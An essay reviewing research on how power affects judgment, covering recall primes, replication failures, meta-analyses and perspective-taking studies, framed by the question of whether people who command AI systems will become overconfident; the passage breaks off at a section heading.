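# How power affects judgment, and whether people who command AI will doubt themselves less

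## What power is and how its effects on judgment are studied

The psychology of power studies how control over other people affects the person who has it. Its best-known claim is that such a person comes to see less of what others see, takes bigger risks and stops listening. Sturm and Antonakis's *Interpersonal Power* traces this worry back to Plato, who wanted to bar from office anyone tempted to use it for himself. The modern claim implies that choosing rulers carefully may not be enough, because even a sensible person may begin to judge worse after taking office.

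Artificial intelligence gives this claim a new application. An AI system that carries out instructions can multiply the effects of one person's decision, much as a large staff does, without making the decision any better. A shopkeeper with a wrong idea about which customers are cheating can offend a few of them in a week. The owner of a large online shop, using software agents to act on the same idea, can close thousands of accounts overnight. This would be concerning even if the owner's judgment stayed the same. It would be worse if having such means also made the owner surer of the idea or harder to talk out of it. Whether there is good reason to expect that depends on what researchers have meant by power and how they have studied it.

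### Power, status and the feeling of power

Most social psychologists define power as asymmetric control over resources or outcomes that other people value. The manager of a café who draws up the weekly rota has power over the waiters, because they care about their hours and have much less control over hers. Keltner, Anderson and Gruenfeld (2003), whose theory prompted much of the later research, define power as a person's relative capacity to change other people's states by providing or withholding resources or by punishing them. The capacity is relative because the waiters have some power over the manager too, such as when they threaten to walk out on a busy Saturday.

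Sturm and Antonakis define power as having the discretion and the means to enforce one's will over others, rather than as control over resources. They point to charismatic leaders, whose followers act out of conviction and not for any reward. Tost (2015), in *When, why, and how do powerholders "feel the power"?*, replies that persuading people is different from enforcing one's will on them. She argues that prevailing over people who remain unpersuaded requires control over something they want, even if it is only approval, and that a role without such control carries no power. Tost's argument seems stronger, and her definition also has a practical advantage, because an experimenter can give a participant control over resources.

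Status is respect from others, and a person can have it without controlling anything. Tost describes a team in which everyone admires Pat, who gives Sandy an order Sandy would rather not follow. If Sandy wants approval from Pat or the team, Pat's status provides a resource, and therefore power. Otherwise, Pat has no way to make Sandy comply, despite having the team's respect.

A person's sense of power is their feeling of being able to influence others. *It's All About Power*, a paper on a German questionnaire for measuring this feeling, gives the example of an employee who has no formal position but makes the decisions in a negotiation. Tost cites research on the opposite case, people who hold structural power but feel powerless. Wei and Jiao (2024), in *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power*, separate objective power, such as a chief executive's, from subjective power, which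 a person may feel without having objective power. Reviews of the field have often assumed that a powerful position reliably makes people feel powerful. Tost doubts this, which matters because a large share of the experiments change the feeling without changing the position. The distinction also matters for AI, because a person whose software obeys every instruction might feel powerful while controlling little that anyone else values.

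Researchers also distinguish social power, which is influence over other people, from personal power, which is freedom from their influence. The café manager has social power over her waiters, but she has little personal power if the owner phones every hour to overrule her. A novelist with enough savings to refuse any commission has plenty of personal power but commands nobody. In *The effects of social vs. personal power on universal dimensions*, one questionnaire item for social power reads "I can easily get other people to do what I want", while the items for personal power cover whether people feel free to do as they wish and whether anyone could force them to act against their will.

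Having power over others may not make people feel more independent of them. *Does Influence Beget Autonomy?* combined new data from 298 students with earlier data from 498 people. Participants recalled an episode in which they controlled others, had no control over others, were free of others' control or were under it, and then rated how much influence and autonomy they had at the time. Leach, Weick and Lammers expected influence to bring autonomy, but people who remembered controlling others reported about as much autonomy as people who remembered having no such control. These are ratings of remembered episodes, mostly by students and online workers, so they are weak evidence about presidents. They do suggest that a finding about command over others may not apply to independence from others, and an AI system that replaces a staff may well increase independence more than command.

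### What counts as good judgment

Here, a person judges well if their beliefs are accurate, their confidence matches that accuracy, and they are ready to be corrected. If someone's confidence is well calibrated, about 80% of the forecasts they make with 80% confidence should come true. If only 60% do, they are overconfident. An accurate person can still be overconfident, like an engineer who is right nine times in ten but always claims to be certain. A novice who is right half the time and says so is well calibrated, but their judgments aren't very useful.

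Readiness to be corrected means changing one's view when someone else has better evidence, and changing it more the better that evidence is. It does not mean giving way to every objection, because many objections are bad. Of the three requirements, this probably matters most when a decision has far-reaching effects, because if people can still point out an error, it may be stopped before it does all its damage.

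This list omits boldness and selfishness, though experiments on power often measure them. A gambler who knows the odds and still bets heavily likes risk but holds no false belief. A manager who keeps the larger share of a bonus may know what the others think of it. Such findings bear on judgment only where the behaviour comes from a mistake about the odds, the consequences or other people.

### Four ways of studying power

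In a recall prime, the easiest method to run, the experimenter asks some participants to write about an incident in which they controlled whether another person got something they wanted, or were in a position to evaluate that person. Others write about an incident in which someone had such power over them, and sometimes a neutral group writes about what they did the day before. All participants then do the task the researcher wants to study. *The problem of demand effects in power studies* (Khademi, Schmid Mast and colleagues, 2021) cites a review in which primes made up 54% of experimental manipulations of power. Primes here include imagined and acted roles as well as recall.

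In a recall prime, participants are randomly assigned an essay to write, so ambitious people are as likely to land in one group as in another. This separates the effect of the treatment from the kind of person who seeks power. But the treatment doesn't give anyone control over anything. At best, the essay changes how powerful participants feel, and the researcher cannot standardise the memories it relies on. One participant might remember running a department, while another remembers babysitting.

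Participants may also work out what the researcher expects and behave accordingly, which is called a demand effect. Sturm and Antonakis consider an experiment in which some participants write about having power and others write about yesterday, and the researcher looks for a positive correlation between writing about power and then making a selfish decision. But writing about power also gives participants a good idea of what the experiment is about. If they then act the way powerful people are supposed to act, the correlation will be positive even if power itself has no effect. Sturm and Antonakis think the danger is smaller with a cognitive task such as the Stroop test, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. If they are right, a prime's effect on test performance is more trustworthy than its effect on how daring participants say they are.

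Researchers can instead give people some real power. *How Power Affects People* (Guinote, 2016) describes experiments in which some participants act as managers on a fixed wage and others as subordinates, whose pay depends on how the managers rate their work. In another experiment it describes, participants assessed applicants for an internship. The researchers told one group that its opinions would count for 30% of the final decision and the other that its opinions would not count.

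Khademi and colleagues built a particularly clean version. They put participants into groups of seven and assigned the roles at random: one allocator, one observer and five receivers. The allocator divides lottery tickets among the receivers as they like, but cannot keep any. The observer watches and has no say. Both earn the same fixed fee, so the allocator controls other people's chances of winning without earning more than the observer, and the instructions never mention power. The real stakes are essential because when a "manager" makes decisions that change nobody's pay, participants are acting a part, and the objections to recall primes apply again.

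Assigning people roles with real control separates the effects of power from those of the person more convincingly than any other method, but the power is small and brief. Participants control some lottery tickets or a modest payment, and only until the session ends. They get this control by luck, so they have not spent years pursuing it, and no circle of assistants has formed around them. Random assignment also shows how power affects volunteers on average, which is slightly different from what people usually want to know. Founders and heads of government did not get their positions by chance, and if power affects very ambitious people differently, an average over volunteers could miss the difference.

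Surveys and archives let researchers study people who hold real positions, where the stakes are genuine and power has had time to affect them. A researcher can compare managers with their subordinates, or examine the records that officials leave behind. But these people were not assigned to their posts at random, which Sturm and Antonakis consider the central weakness of field research on power. If officials are more corrupt than other citizens, office may have corrupted them, or corrupt people may have sought office. Adjusting for personality helps only to the extent that researchers have measured the relevant traits. Questionnaires have a further problem when people rate both their own power and their own behaviour, because a flattering view of themselves will raise both ratings.

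One partial solution is to follow the same people through different roles. *Who will attack the competitors?*, a study of negative campaigning by political parties, includes an analysis of 41 politicians who changed roles across four election campaigns and together put out more than 2,300 press releases. The analysis compares each politician only with himself or herself in another role, so a constant temperament cannot explain any difference. This deals with much of the selection problem, but it does not show whether the politician thinks differently, since someone who writes differently after a promotion may only be doing what the new job requires.

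Finally, writers assemble case studies of individual leaders from biographies, diaries, medical histories and the memories of colleagues. No laboratory can imitate ten years at the head of a government, and a good biography can establish whether a leader's contempt for advice was already there at thirty or appeared only after the second election victory. But case studies are weak evidence of cause. Most people who reach the top of a government have wanted to be there for a long time, so the effect of power is very hard to separate from the character that led them to seek it. Age, illness and exhaustion can also change them during the same years. Writers tend to pick leaders whose stories ended badly, and they know the ending when they interpret the beginning. A case can show that a change of some kind happened to someone in office, but not how often such changes happen or whether the same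 person would have changed anyway.

### The missing control group

Even a well-run experiment can't show whether power or powerlessness changed people's judgment unless it includes a neutral group. Suppose that people who wrote about having power move 30% of the way towards an adviser's estimate, people who wrote about lacking power move 50% of the way, and a neutral group wrote about an ordinary day. If the neutral group moves 50% of the way, having power made people less open to advice. If it moves 30%, having power changed nothing, and lacking power made people more open to advice. If it moves 40%, both had an effect.

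Most studies have no control group. Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues (2018), in *Low power individuals in social power research*, reviewed 399 studies from 153 articles and found that 257 of them (64.4%) compared high power only with low power. Another 68 (17%) had high-power, low-power and control groups. Of the remaining 74, 71 compared high power with a control group and 3 compared low power with one. Comparing only high with low power can't show which of them caused a difference, but researchers credited it to high power in 52.5% of the studies that did this, and to low power in 6.2%.

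Studies may omit a neutral group partly for theoretical reasons. Approach-inhibition theory holds that power directs people to rewards and lack of power directs them to threats. It treats the two conditions as opposite ends of one scale, which makes a neutral group seem unnecessary. Schaerer and colleagues think this assumption sometimes fails. Because their relationship is unequal, a boss and a subordinate may each see the other as a means to an end in a way that two colleagues of equal rank would not. High and low power would then push people in the same direction, and a study that compared only those two groups would find no difference and miss the effect.

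Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues (2016) warned in *Psychological science's preoccupation with the powerful* that researchers overestimate the effect of high power when they compare a high-power group only with a control group and include no low-power group. It is also unclear what a neutral experience of power would be. Leach and colleagues had their neutral group write about the last time they went grocery shopping, and acknowledged that they chose this task because they lacked a properly validated alternative.

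The gap is serious for the question about AI because many of the people who acquire capable AI systems will start from an ordinary position, not one of low power. The relevant comparison for them is between high power and a neutral state, which Schaerer and colleagues found in 139 of the 399 studies.

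## Why power might change people, and how well the experiments hold up

Most experiments on power test some version of approach-inhibition theory. According to Keltner and colleagues, people with power can get more rewards and are freer to pursue them, which activates the approach system and moves them towards what they want. People without power face more threats, punishment and social constraint. These activate the inhibition system, which interrupts whatever they are doing and makes them look out for trouble.

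Suppose a teacher becomes head of her school. She now controls the budget and the timetable, and few people can tell her off. The theory predicts that she will notice more opportunities, such as a grant that would pay for a new science block, and be in better spirits. Her thinking should become more automatic, meaning quick and reliant on habit, and she should say and do what occurs to her with less hesitation. By contrast, a trainee at the same school should worry more, watch for criticism, think hard about what other people want from him and keep quiet in meetings.

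The head's judgment could suffer if she misses a warning because she is looking for opportunities, or if she applies an old habit to a new problem. But the theory alone doesn't imply that she will do either. Her habits may be excellent after twenty years of teaching, and the trainee's careful thinking may go mostly into working out whether people like him.

### Distance and goals as rival explanations

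Magee and Smith argue that power creates social distance because powerful people depend less on others. The trainee needs the head's good opinion much more than she needs his, so she has less reason to feel close to him than he has to feel close to her. In Magee and Smith's account, this distance makes her think more abstractly. Guinote reports that Smith and Trope had already argued in 2006 that such abstract thinking helps powerful people grasp the gist of a situation. The head would understand the school's purpose more clearly but be less aware of how the trainee's week is going.

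Guinote thinks that power makes people act sooner on whatever goal is foremost at the time, work harder at it and ignore whatever seems irrelevant to it. The goal may come from their job, the task at hand or their own character, and she argues that it usually isn't pleasure. She keeps the approach system from Keltner's theory but drops the emphasis on good moods and rewards.

These accounts imply different things about self-control. If power makes people pursue rewards and act without hesitation, the head should find it harder to turn down a pleasant lunch when she has a dull report to finish. If power makes her think abstractly, she should find it easier, because she will focus more on the report's purpose than on the tedium of writing it. On Guinote's account, the effect depends on whether the report serves her main goal.

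They also differ on how she will treat other people. Approach-inhibition theory and the distance account both suggest that she will be less attentive to her staff. On Guinote's account, she could be more attentive, depending on her goal. If she wants to stop teachers from leaving, she may be the first to notice that one of them is miserable, but she may be the last if she wants better exam results. If Guinote's account is right, power makes only some people blind to others, depending on what they are trying to do.

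Many of the best-known findings don't show which account is right. In *From power to action*, the paper that introduced the recall prime, Galinsky, Gruenfeld and Magee (2003) argued that having power leads directly to taking action. In one of their experiments, a fan blew cold air in participants' faces, and people who had written about having power were more likely to move it. An active approach system would explain this, but so would a stronger focus on the goal of being comfortable. Feeling distant from the experimenter might also explain it, by making participants worry less about whether they were allowed to touch the fan.

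### What two large reviews found

In *The approach-inhibition theory of power*, Sabey and colleagues (2025) carried out the first meta-analysis of research on how power affects people. They combined 1,712 effects from 813 independent samples, with 269,534 participants, and concluded that the theory is well supported. Power was associated with more attention to rewards, more positive feeling, more automatic thinking and less inhibited behaviour, and with less of the anxious vigilance that the theory attributes to the powerless. The links with approach were larger than the links with inhibition. Power appeared to influence behaviour mostly through feeling, and less through attention and thought.

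The difference between approach and inhibition is a comparison of two kinds of outcome. Without neutral groups, it can't show whether having power or lacking it produced either outcome. *Why power makes people bolder*, an article from the W. P. Carey School of Business at Sabey's university, misreads the difference as showing that feeling powerful pushes people towards action more strongly than feeling powerless pushes them towards caution.

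The prominence of feeling seems to favour Keltner's version of the theory over Guinote's, which gives good moods a minor role. The article also lists gratitude, along with pride and happiness, among the emotions that powerful people feel more. More gratitude would be odd if power makes other people seem remote, as the distance account claims. But combined correlations cannot show what causes what. Power may lift people's mood and so make them bolder, but acting boldly may also lift their mood, or cheerful people may rate themselves as more powerful.

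Wei and Jiao's smaller meta-analysis gives a better idea of how large the effects are. They combined 261 effects from 154 studies and, after correcting for unreliable measurement, found that power had a correlation of 0.20 with approach behaviour and −0.14 with inhibited behaviour. A correlation of 0.20 means that power accounts for about 4% of the variation in approach behaviour. Someone who guessed that the more powerful of two colleagues was the bolder one would be right only slightly more often than by tossing a coin.

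Results also vary widely between studies. Wei and Jiao estimate that the true correlation between power and approach behaviour ranges from −0.14 to 0.51 across the middle 80% of settings, so in some settings power goes with slightly less approach behaviour. Culture may explain part of this variation, since the link between feeling powerful and approach behaviour was stronger in countries where people more readily accept inequalities of power. On the index they used, China scores 80 and the United States 40, and their estimate implies a correlation about 0.16 higher in China, which is large compared with the average of 0.20. But countries, and the researchers who work in them, differ in many other ways that could also explain the pattern.

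Their most useful comparison is between objective power, such as a person's rank, and the feeling of power:

| | Approach behaviour | Inhibited behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Objective power | 0.09 (39 effects) | 0.09 (5 effects) |
| Felt power | 0.23 (154 effects) | −0.16 (63 effects) |

On these figures, rank accounts for less than 1% of the variation in approach behaviour. Rank and felt power correlate at 0.42, so a promotion probably makes many people feel more powerful, but plenty of high-ranking people don't feel powerful. Wei and Jiao conclude that rank makes people bolder mainly by making them feel powerful, and that rank without that feeling may make them more inhibited.

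The first conclusion is plausible, but the second depends on the five effects in the table's top right cell. The estimate for that cell falls outside the 80% range Wei and Jiao give for it, 0.16 to 0.55, so the table probably has an error.

Some of the gap between 0.23 and 0.09 may come from how felt power was studied. Wei and Jiao's category of felt power combines experiments that used recall primes and role-plays with questionnaires in which people rated their own influence. Demand effects in the experiments and flattering self-ratings in the questionnaires would both inflate the correlation for felt power, but they would have little effect on a correlation between a chief executive's rank and the company's spending.

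An even bigger problem for the question of judgment is that these averages combine very different behaviours. Wei and Jiao's list of approach behaviours includes aggression, corruption and excessive takeovers, but also seeking advice, accepting suggestions and taking another person's perspective. A powerful manager who listened more than her colleagues would raise the average for approach behaviour, and so would one who bullied them. We therefore can't tell from a positive overall correlation whether power makes people harder to correct. For that, we have to look separately at studies of advice and perspective-taking.

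### Recall primes under stricter tests

Much of the experimental support for these theories comes from recall primes, in which participants write about a time they had power. *The impact of power on implicit attitudes toward violence*, published in 2026, still uses one. It isn't always clear what writing these essays changes. *A two-factor scale of perceived power* points out that earlier recall tasks often conflated influence over others with freedom from their influence. For example, a participant might write about running a team and remember mainly that nobody was checking up on her.

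Other researchers have sometimes failed to find the effects reported for recall primes. In 2012, Burgmer and Englich reported that people who had recalled having power were much better at golf putting and darts. The differences between groups were 0.71 and 0.73 standard deviations, which is very large for three minutes of writing. In the putting experiment, people in the power group holed 3.28 putts on average, compared with 2.28 in the control group.

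Cusack, Vezenkova and colleagues (2015), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)*, repeated the putting experiment with 73 students. The power group holed an average of 4.25 of eight putts and the control group 4.05, a difference well within chance. Because these students were better at the task than the original participants, the researchers doubled the distance and tested 70 more people. The averages were then 2.31 and 1.71, a larger difference but still not statistically significant. They also ran two online experiments in which participants traced a drawing while seeing their movements inverted. Across all four experiments, with 603 people in total, the difference was 0.09 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.22.

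The participants had followed the instructions. In the first experiment, raters who did not know the hypothesis scored the power group's essays at 5.43 for power on an eight-point scale, against 1.25 for the control group's essays about an interaction the day before. Yet when the writers rated how much in charge they had felt in the situation they described, the groups barely differed, at 3.53 and 3.27 on a five-point scale. The second experiment produced a clear difference in the writers' own ratings, but still no reliable improvement in putting.

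A prime could fail to improve golf putting and still affect how people think. Self-control is closer to judgment, and the theories make opposite predictions about it. *Does Power Increase Self-Control?* (2017) addressed this disagreement, with the subtitle "Episodic Priming May Not Provide the Answer". Episodic priming is another name for the recall prime. If the prime doesn't reliably affect self-control in either direction, it can't be used to choose between the theories.

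Other ways of priming power also have problems. *Experimenters' Expectations May Shape Priming Results*, an article by the Association for Psychological Science, describes five experiments by Gilder and Heerey. In the first, a computer randomly made each participant a "boss" or an "employee", and the label had no detectable effect on a test of attention. In the other four, participants unscrambled sentences designed to make them feel powerful or powerless. The experimenters thought they knew each participant's group, but the computer secretly put half the participants in the opposite group.

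In all four experiments, participants' behaviour depended more on which group the experimenter believed they were in than on the prime they had received. The tasks included taking risks, approach behaviour and choosing between abstract and concrete descriptions of everyday actions, so the results weaken the case for both approach-inhibition theory and the distance account. Participants also tended to rate the experimenter as friendlier and more trustworthy when the experimenter thought they were in the high-power group, which suggests that experimenters treated the two groups differently without realising it. Gilder and Heerey do not claim that this invalidates all earlier priming research. Experimenters' beliefs can't explain results from online studies in which participants never meet an experimenter.

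But online participants can still guess what a study is about. Khademi and colleagues tested this with 1,632 people, comparing a recall prime with their method of giving participants real control over lottery tickets. Considerably more people worked out the hypothesis when they received the prime, and asking participants how powerful they felt before measuring their behaviour also made them more likely to work it out. Power had a small effect on how willing people said they were to take risks, but no significant effect on either of two measures where their choices affected how much money they received.

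Power posing, a related technique, has replicated less well. In 2010, Carney, Cuddy and Yap proposed that briefly holding an expansive posture changes people's hormones and makes them take more risks. Khademi and colleagues cite later replications that found no effect on the stress hormone cortisol or on risk-taking, although people did report feeling more powerful. Even that effect is uncertain. In *Embodying Power*, a preregistered experiment with 305 participants, people in expansive poses reported feeling less powerful than people in contracted ones, and posture did not affect a gambling decision.

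### Does the prime fail only when remembering is hard?

Lammers, Dubois and colleagues (2017) defend the recall prime in *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power*. They build on an old finding that people who had to list twelve examples of their own assertive behaviour later rated themselves as less assertive than people who had to list six. The people who listed twelve had more evidence of their assertiveness, but they found it hard to come up with and seem to have concluded that they couldn't be very assertive. Lammers and colleagues argue that someone who struggles to remember having power may likewise conclude that they don't usually have any, and the prime will fail.

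They tested this in four online experiments. In the first three, participants recalled having or lacking power, answered questions measuring the outcome, and then rated how easy the memory was to retrieve. Among people who found it easy, those who recalled having power felt more confident, were slower to obey a landlord's request to move out and were more willing to break a speed limit. Among people who found it difficult, these differences disappeared or leaned the other way.

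In these experiments, Lammers and colleagues measured ease of recall after the task, so it could reflect other differences between people. They acknowledge, for example, that people who easily remember having power may hold more powerful jobs. In the fourth experiment, they instead made the task easier or harder by asking 202 people for either two or eight memories of having or lacking power. With two memories, average confidence was 5.26 out of 7 in the high-power group and 4.09 in the low-power group. With eight, the averages were nearly equal, at 4.76 and 4.62.

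Lammers and colleagues think this also answers the worry that participants merely behave as they think the researcher expects. People who have to describe eight occasions of having power should find the study's purpose more obvious than people who describe two, but the effect was weaker for them. This is a good argument that guessing the purpose doesn't explain the whole effect, though it could still explain part of it. Khademi and colleagues measured the guessing directly and found a lot of it.

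In the fourth experiment, the groups with the easy task contained 116 people and the groups with the hard task only 86. An even random split would produce a gap that large only about one time in thirty. The gap may have been chance, but people who had to produce eight memories for fifty cents may also have been more likely to quit. If so, those who stayed would differ from those who left, and random assignment would do much less to make the groups comparable.

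The two experiments on confidence may also have been too small. In both, difficulty weakened or removed the effect without reversing it, and Blake (2020) warns that researchers need surprisingly large samples to detect this pattern reliably. The first experiment had 97 participants. The results may still be right, but researchers need to repeat them with many more people before anyone uses them to explain away failures elsewhere.

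Even if the defence is right, a researcher who gives the prime to an ordinary group of people should often expect to find no effect, which is roughly what the critics say. Across the first three experiments, average ratings of ease were above 5 on a seven-point scale, so most participants found remembering fairly easy. Yet at that average level of ease, the prime had no significant effect on disobedience or willingness to speed. It worked only for people who found remembering unusually easy.

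The defence also does little to support the golf result. Cusack and colleagues did not measure ease, but they looked separately at people for whom the prime seemed to have worked. They compared 20 people in the power group who said they had felt strongly in charge with 20 in the control group who said they had not. The power group averaged 4.35 putts and the control group 3.95. So few people can't rule out a moderate effect, but nothing suggests that including participants who failed to respond to the prime had obscured a large one.

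### Why combining studies does not remove their errors

This section gives a lot of weight to a few failed experiments, even though the meta-analysis by Sabey and colleagues has almost 270,000 participants. Combining studies reduces random error, because random overestimates and underestimates tend to cancel out, but it doesn't remove errors that all lean in the same direction.

If power had no effect on some behaviour, and 1,000 teams each tested it on 50 people with a power prime and 50 without, about 25 teams would find a statistically significant effect in the expected direction by chance. If only those 25 published, their average effect would be about 0.47 standard deviations, because a study of this size needs an effect of about 0.4 to reach significance. A meta-analysis of the published studies would cover 2,500 people and put the effect between roughly 0.39 and 0.55, a narrow range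 that excludes the true effect of zero.

Real journals also filter results, though less severely than this. Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) notes that Sterling found in 1959 that psychology journals were reporting success rates of 90% or more, which was implausible if their studies had only a modest chance of detecting a real effect. Sterling and colleagues found the same problem in 1995. The most likely explanation is that studies without significant results were not being published.

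Researchers can check whether missing studies have skewed a result, though some of the checks are weak. Wei and Jiao included dissertations in their search, which helps because students often have to write up whatever they find. They also checked whether the results were spread symmetrically around the average, and calculated a fail-safe number, which is the number of unpublished studies with no effect needed to make the overall result non-significant. For approach behaviour, the number was 8,620, far above the usual threshold. This makes it unlikely that missing studies explain the whole correlation, but the true correlation could be half the published one and the fail-safe number would still be high. For the five effects linking objective power to inhibition, the number was 15, below the threshold of 35, so Wei and Jiao applied a further correction.

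None of these checks can detect an error built into the studies. If participants asked to recall a time they had power describe themselves as bold because they have guessed the hypothesis, the unpublished studies will contain the same error as the published ones. Finding all the unpublished studies would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove the error. Flattering self-ratings in questionnaires cause the same problem.

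The golf experiments show on a small scale how the original studies can affect a combined result. Among Cusack and colleagues' own 603 participants, the effect was 0.09, with a confidence interval that included zero. Adding the 82 people from Burgmer and Englich's two experiments, who made up 12 per cent of the combined sample, doubled the estimate to 0.19 and made it statistically significant, with an interval from 0.001 to 0.38.

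## Whether power weakens perspective-taking

Perspective-taking means working out what another person sees, knows, thinks or feels. Someone can be good at one part of it and bad at another, though researchers often treat it as a single ability. For example, a head teacher sketching a map for a parent across her desk has to picture it from the parent's side. When she emails her staff about "the new arrangement", she has to remember that only the governors have heard of it. When a trainee tells her he is fine, she has to judge from his face whether he is.

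To show the parent the map the right way up, she has to see it from the parent's viewpoint. To write a clear email, she has to allow for what her staff don't know, and to tell how the trainee feels, she has to read emotion. If she leaves the map upside down for the parent, she may hold no false belief, because she may have noticed and not bothered to turn it round. But if she wrongly assumes that her staff understood the email or that the trainee is happy, she may base other decisions on that mistake. Allowing for what others don't know and reading emotion therefore matter more for judgment than seeing from another person's viewpoint.

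Compassion is also different from reading someone's feelings accurately, because the head could see exactly how miserable the trainee is and not care, or care a great deal and still misread him.

### The experiments behind the claim

*Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (Galinsky, Magee and colleagues, 2006) provides much of the evidence that power weakens perspective-taking. It reports four experiments and a correlational study. In the first experiment, participants recalled having or lacking power and then drew a letter E on their forehead. If they drew it to read correctly from their own viewpoint, it looked backwards to anyone facing them. According to Kellogg Insight's *Losing Touch* (2009), people who had recalled having power were three times as likely to draw it that way as those who had recalled lacking it, after the researchers controlled for gender and handedness.

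The task shows which viewpoint people adopt spontaneously, but not whether they can adopt another, since almost anyone can draw an E for someone else to read if asked.

The next experiment tested whether people allow for what others don't know. *Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues, 2016) describes how 42 students wrote about having power or being under someone else's power, did two unrelated tasks and then read a story. In the story, they and a colleague went to a fancy restaurant recommended by the colleague's friend and had a bad meal. The colleague then emailed the friend to say that the restaurant was "marvelous, just marvelous". The students could tell that this was sarcastic because they knew about the bad meal, but the friend didn't know about it. The students rated how sincere the friend would think the message was.

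Students who had written about having power gave an average rating of 3.74, and those who had written about lacking it gave 4.84, where a higher number means more sincere. The difference was 0.77 standard deviations, which means a randomly chosen student from the low-power group would give a higher rating than one from the high-power group about 71% of the time. In another experiment, people in the high-power group were less likely to take into account that others didn't know what they knew.

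Galinsky and colleagues concluded that people with power rely too heavily on their own vantage point. But the restaurant story has no clear right answer. The friend might suspect sarcasm just from the repetition in "marvelous, just marvelous," so a student who expected the friend to detect sarcasm hadn't necessarily forgotten what the friend didn't know.

The emotion experiment avoids this problem. Participants looked at 24 pictures of faces and decided whether each showed happiness, sadness, fear or anger. People given the high-power prime made more mistakes than a control group. This is the paper's best evidence that having power makes judgment worse, because the answers could be wrong and the comparison was with ordinary participants. The forehead and restaurant experiments compared high-power participants only with people who had recalled lacking power, who may have been unusually attentive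 to others.

In the correlational study, people who scored higher on measures of power scored lower on measures of perspective-taking. This fits the claim that power weakens perspective-taking, but the influence could run the other way, since someone who rarely wonders what other people think may find it easier to feel in charge.

### What happened when other researchers repeated them

*Many Labs 3* ran the same set of studies, including the restaurant story, at 20 sites in the United States and Canada and with an online sample. Galinsky and Inesi, two of the original researchers, advised on the project's design. Among 2,969 participants, the average rating was 3.75 after recalling having power and 3.80 after recalling lacking it. The difference was 0.03 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.10.

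Even at the top of that interval, a randomly chosen member of the low-power group would give the more sincere rating only about 53% of the time. About 5% of the separate samples showed a significant effect in the predicted direction, which could easily happen by chance. Ebersole and colleagues also found no sign that the prime worked better on people who wrote longer essays.

Participants did several other tasks in the same session, which might have weakened the prime. They were paying at least some attention, because the Stroop test produced its usual large effect. But that effect is so robust that it is little evidence that a more delicate one could have appeared under the same conditions. Several other published findings also failed to replicate in the project, perhaps because the sessions were a poor setting or because the original findings were weak. Still, the sample was about seventy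 times the size of the original, so it is hard to believe in anything like the original effect.

The high-power groups in the two studies gave almost identical average ratings (3.74 and 3.75), while the low-power groups differed by more than a point (4.84 and 3.80). If the original effect was real, it may have come from students who became more careful about what the friend knew after recalling a time they lacked power. Neither study had a neutral group, so they can't settle this, and students at different universities may also read the email differently.

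Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, repeated the forehead task in person and ran versions of it online with American and British participants. Only the American online sample leaned in the predicted direction. The overall odds ratio was 0.85, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.33. An odds ratio of 1 would mean that the prime made no difference to which way people drew the letter. The interval rules out either group being three times as likely as the other to draw it from their own viewpoint, since that would require an odds ratio above 3 or below a third. A much smaller effect remains possible.

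Researchers have scrutinized the emotion experiment less. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists only *Many Labs 3*, which did not repeat that experiment. The atlas also leaves out the replications of the forehead experiment, so it may be missing others. On this record, researchers have retested the two weaker designs and found little, while the only evidence from the better design, the emotion experiment, is the original result.

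All of these replications used recall primes or close variants, which have the weaknesses already described. So although the replications undermine the evidence that power weakens perspective-taking, they don't show that people who run a company for years would be just as good at it as before.

### Does power change how the brain responds to other people?

In *Power Changes How the Brain Responds to Others* (2014), Hogeveen, Inzlicht and Obhi studied the question through motor resonance, in which watching someone act activates some of the brain networks the observer would use to perform the same action. Obhi told the Rubin Museum in an interview that social psychologists had already found that people who feel powerful don't mimic less powerful people very much, while people who feel powerless mimic the powerful quite a bit. He and his colleagues wanted to see whether brain activity showed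 the same difference.

The researchers used a recall prime and included a neutral group. Everyone then watched a video of a hand squeezing a rubber ball while the researchers applied magnetic pulses to the part of the brain that controls the hand. Each pulse makes a hand muscle respond, and electrodes on the skin record how strongly. Since the pulse always has the same intensity, a stronger response means that this part of the brain was more ready to act. The researchers took this readiness as a measure of how much participants were mirroring the hand in the video.

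People who had recalled having power showed less motor resonance than people who had recalled lacking it. The abstract doesn't report how either group compared with the neutral group, so the difference may have come from powerlessness.

Both journalists and psychologists drew large conclusions from this study. Association for Psychological Science's *Power Can Literally Go to Your Head* reported that feeling powerful can impede "the brain's empathic functioning". KMUW's *A Sense of Power Can Do a Number on Your Brain* (2013) presented the study as evidence that power fundamentally changes how the brain works. But every change in mood or attention involves some change in the brain, and a change that follows a short essay might fade soon afterwards. The headline of The Varsity's *Being richer makes us worse people, study says* (2014) is about wealth, although the study compared people who had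 written different essays, not people with different incomes. The article itself is more cautious and mentions that scientists wanted the experiment repeated with more people.

The bigger problem is that the experiment measured motor resonance and didn't test understanding. Participants watched a hand squeeze a ball and didn't have to work out what the person wanted, knew or felt. A manager with a weak motor response to a waiter carrying plates might still know that he is exhausted because she has seen the rota, while another with a strong response might have no idea. Motor resonance may help people understand each other, but to show that power impairs understanding by weakening resonance, an experiment would have to measure both resonance and accuracy, and show that the change in resonance explains the change in accuracy.

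In *Differential Motor Facilitation During Action Observation in Followers and Leaders on Instagram*, Farwaha and Obhi (2019) measured the same muscle response in "leaders", students who had more Instagram followers than accounts they followed, and "followers", who had the opposite pattern. When the students watched the hand, the response rose by 13.9% in the followers and fell by 26.2% in the leaders. Farwaha and Obhi describe motor excitation as "tantamount to interpersonal sensitivity", which assumes a link between the two that still needs to be shown. They tested 38 students but analysed only 27, mostly because the others' signals were too unclear. They also couldn't assign people a following at random, and a large following is closer to status than to power.

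Studies of responses to pain haven't produced a clear picture either. Ma, Wu and Zhang (2019), in *The Role of Social Power in Neural Responses to Others' Pain*, used a recall prime and recorded brain activity while people looked at pictures of others in painful situations. They noted at the outset that researchers had reached little consensus on how power shapes empathic responses.

### Experiments in which power helped

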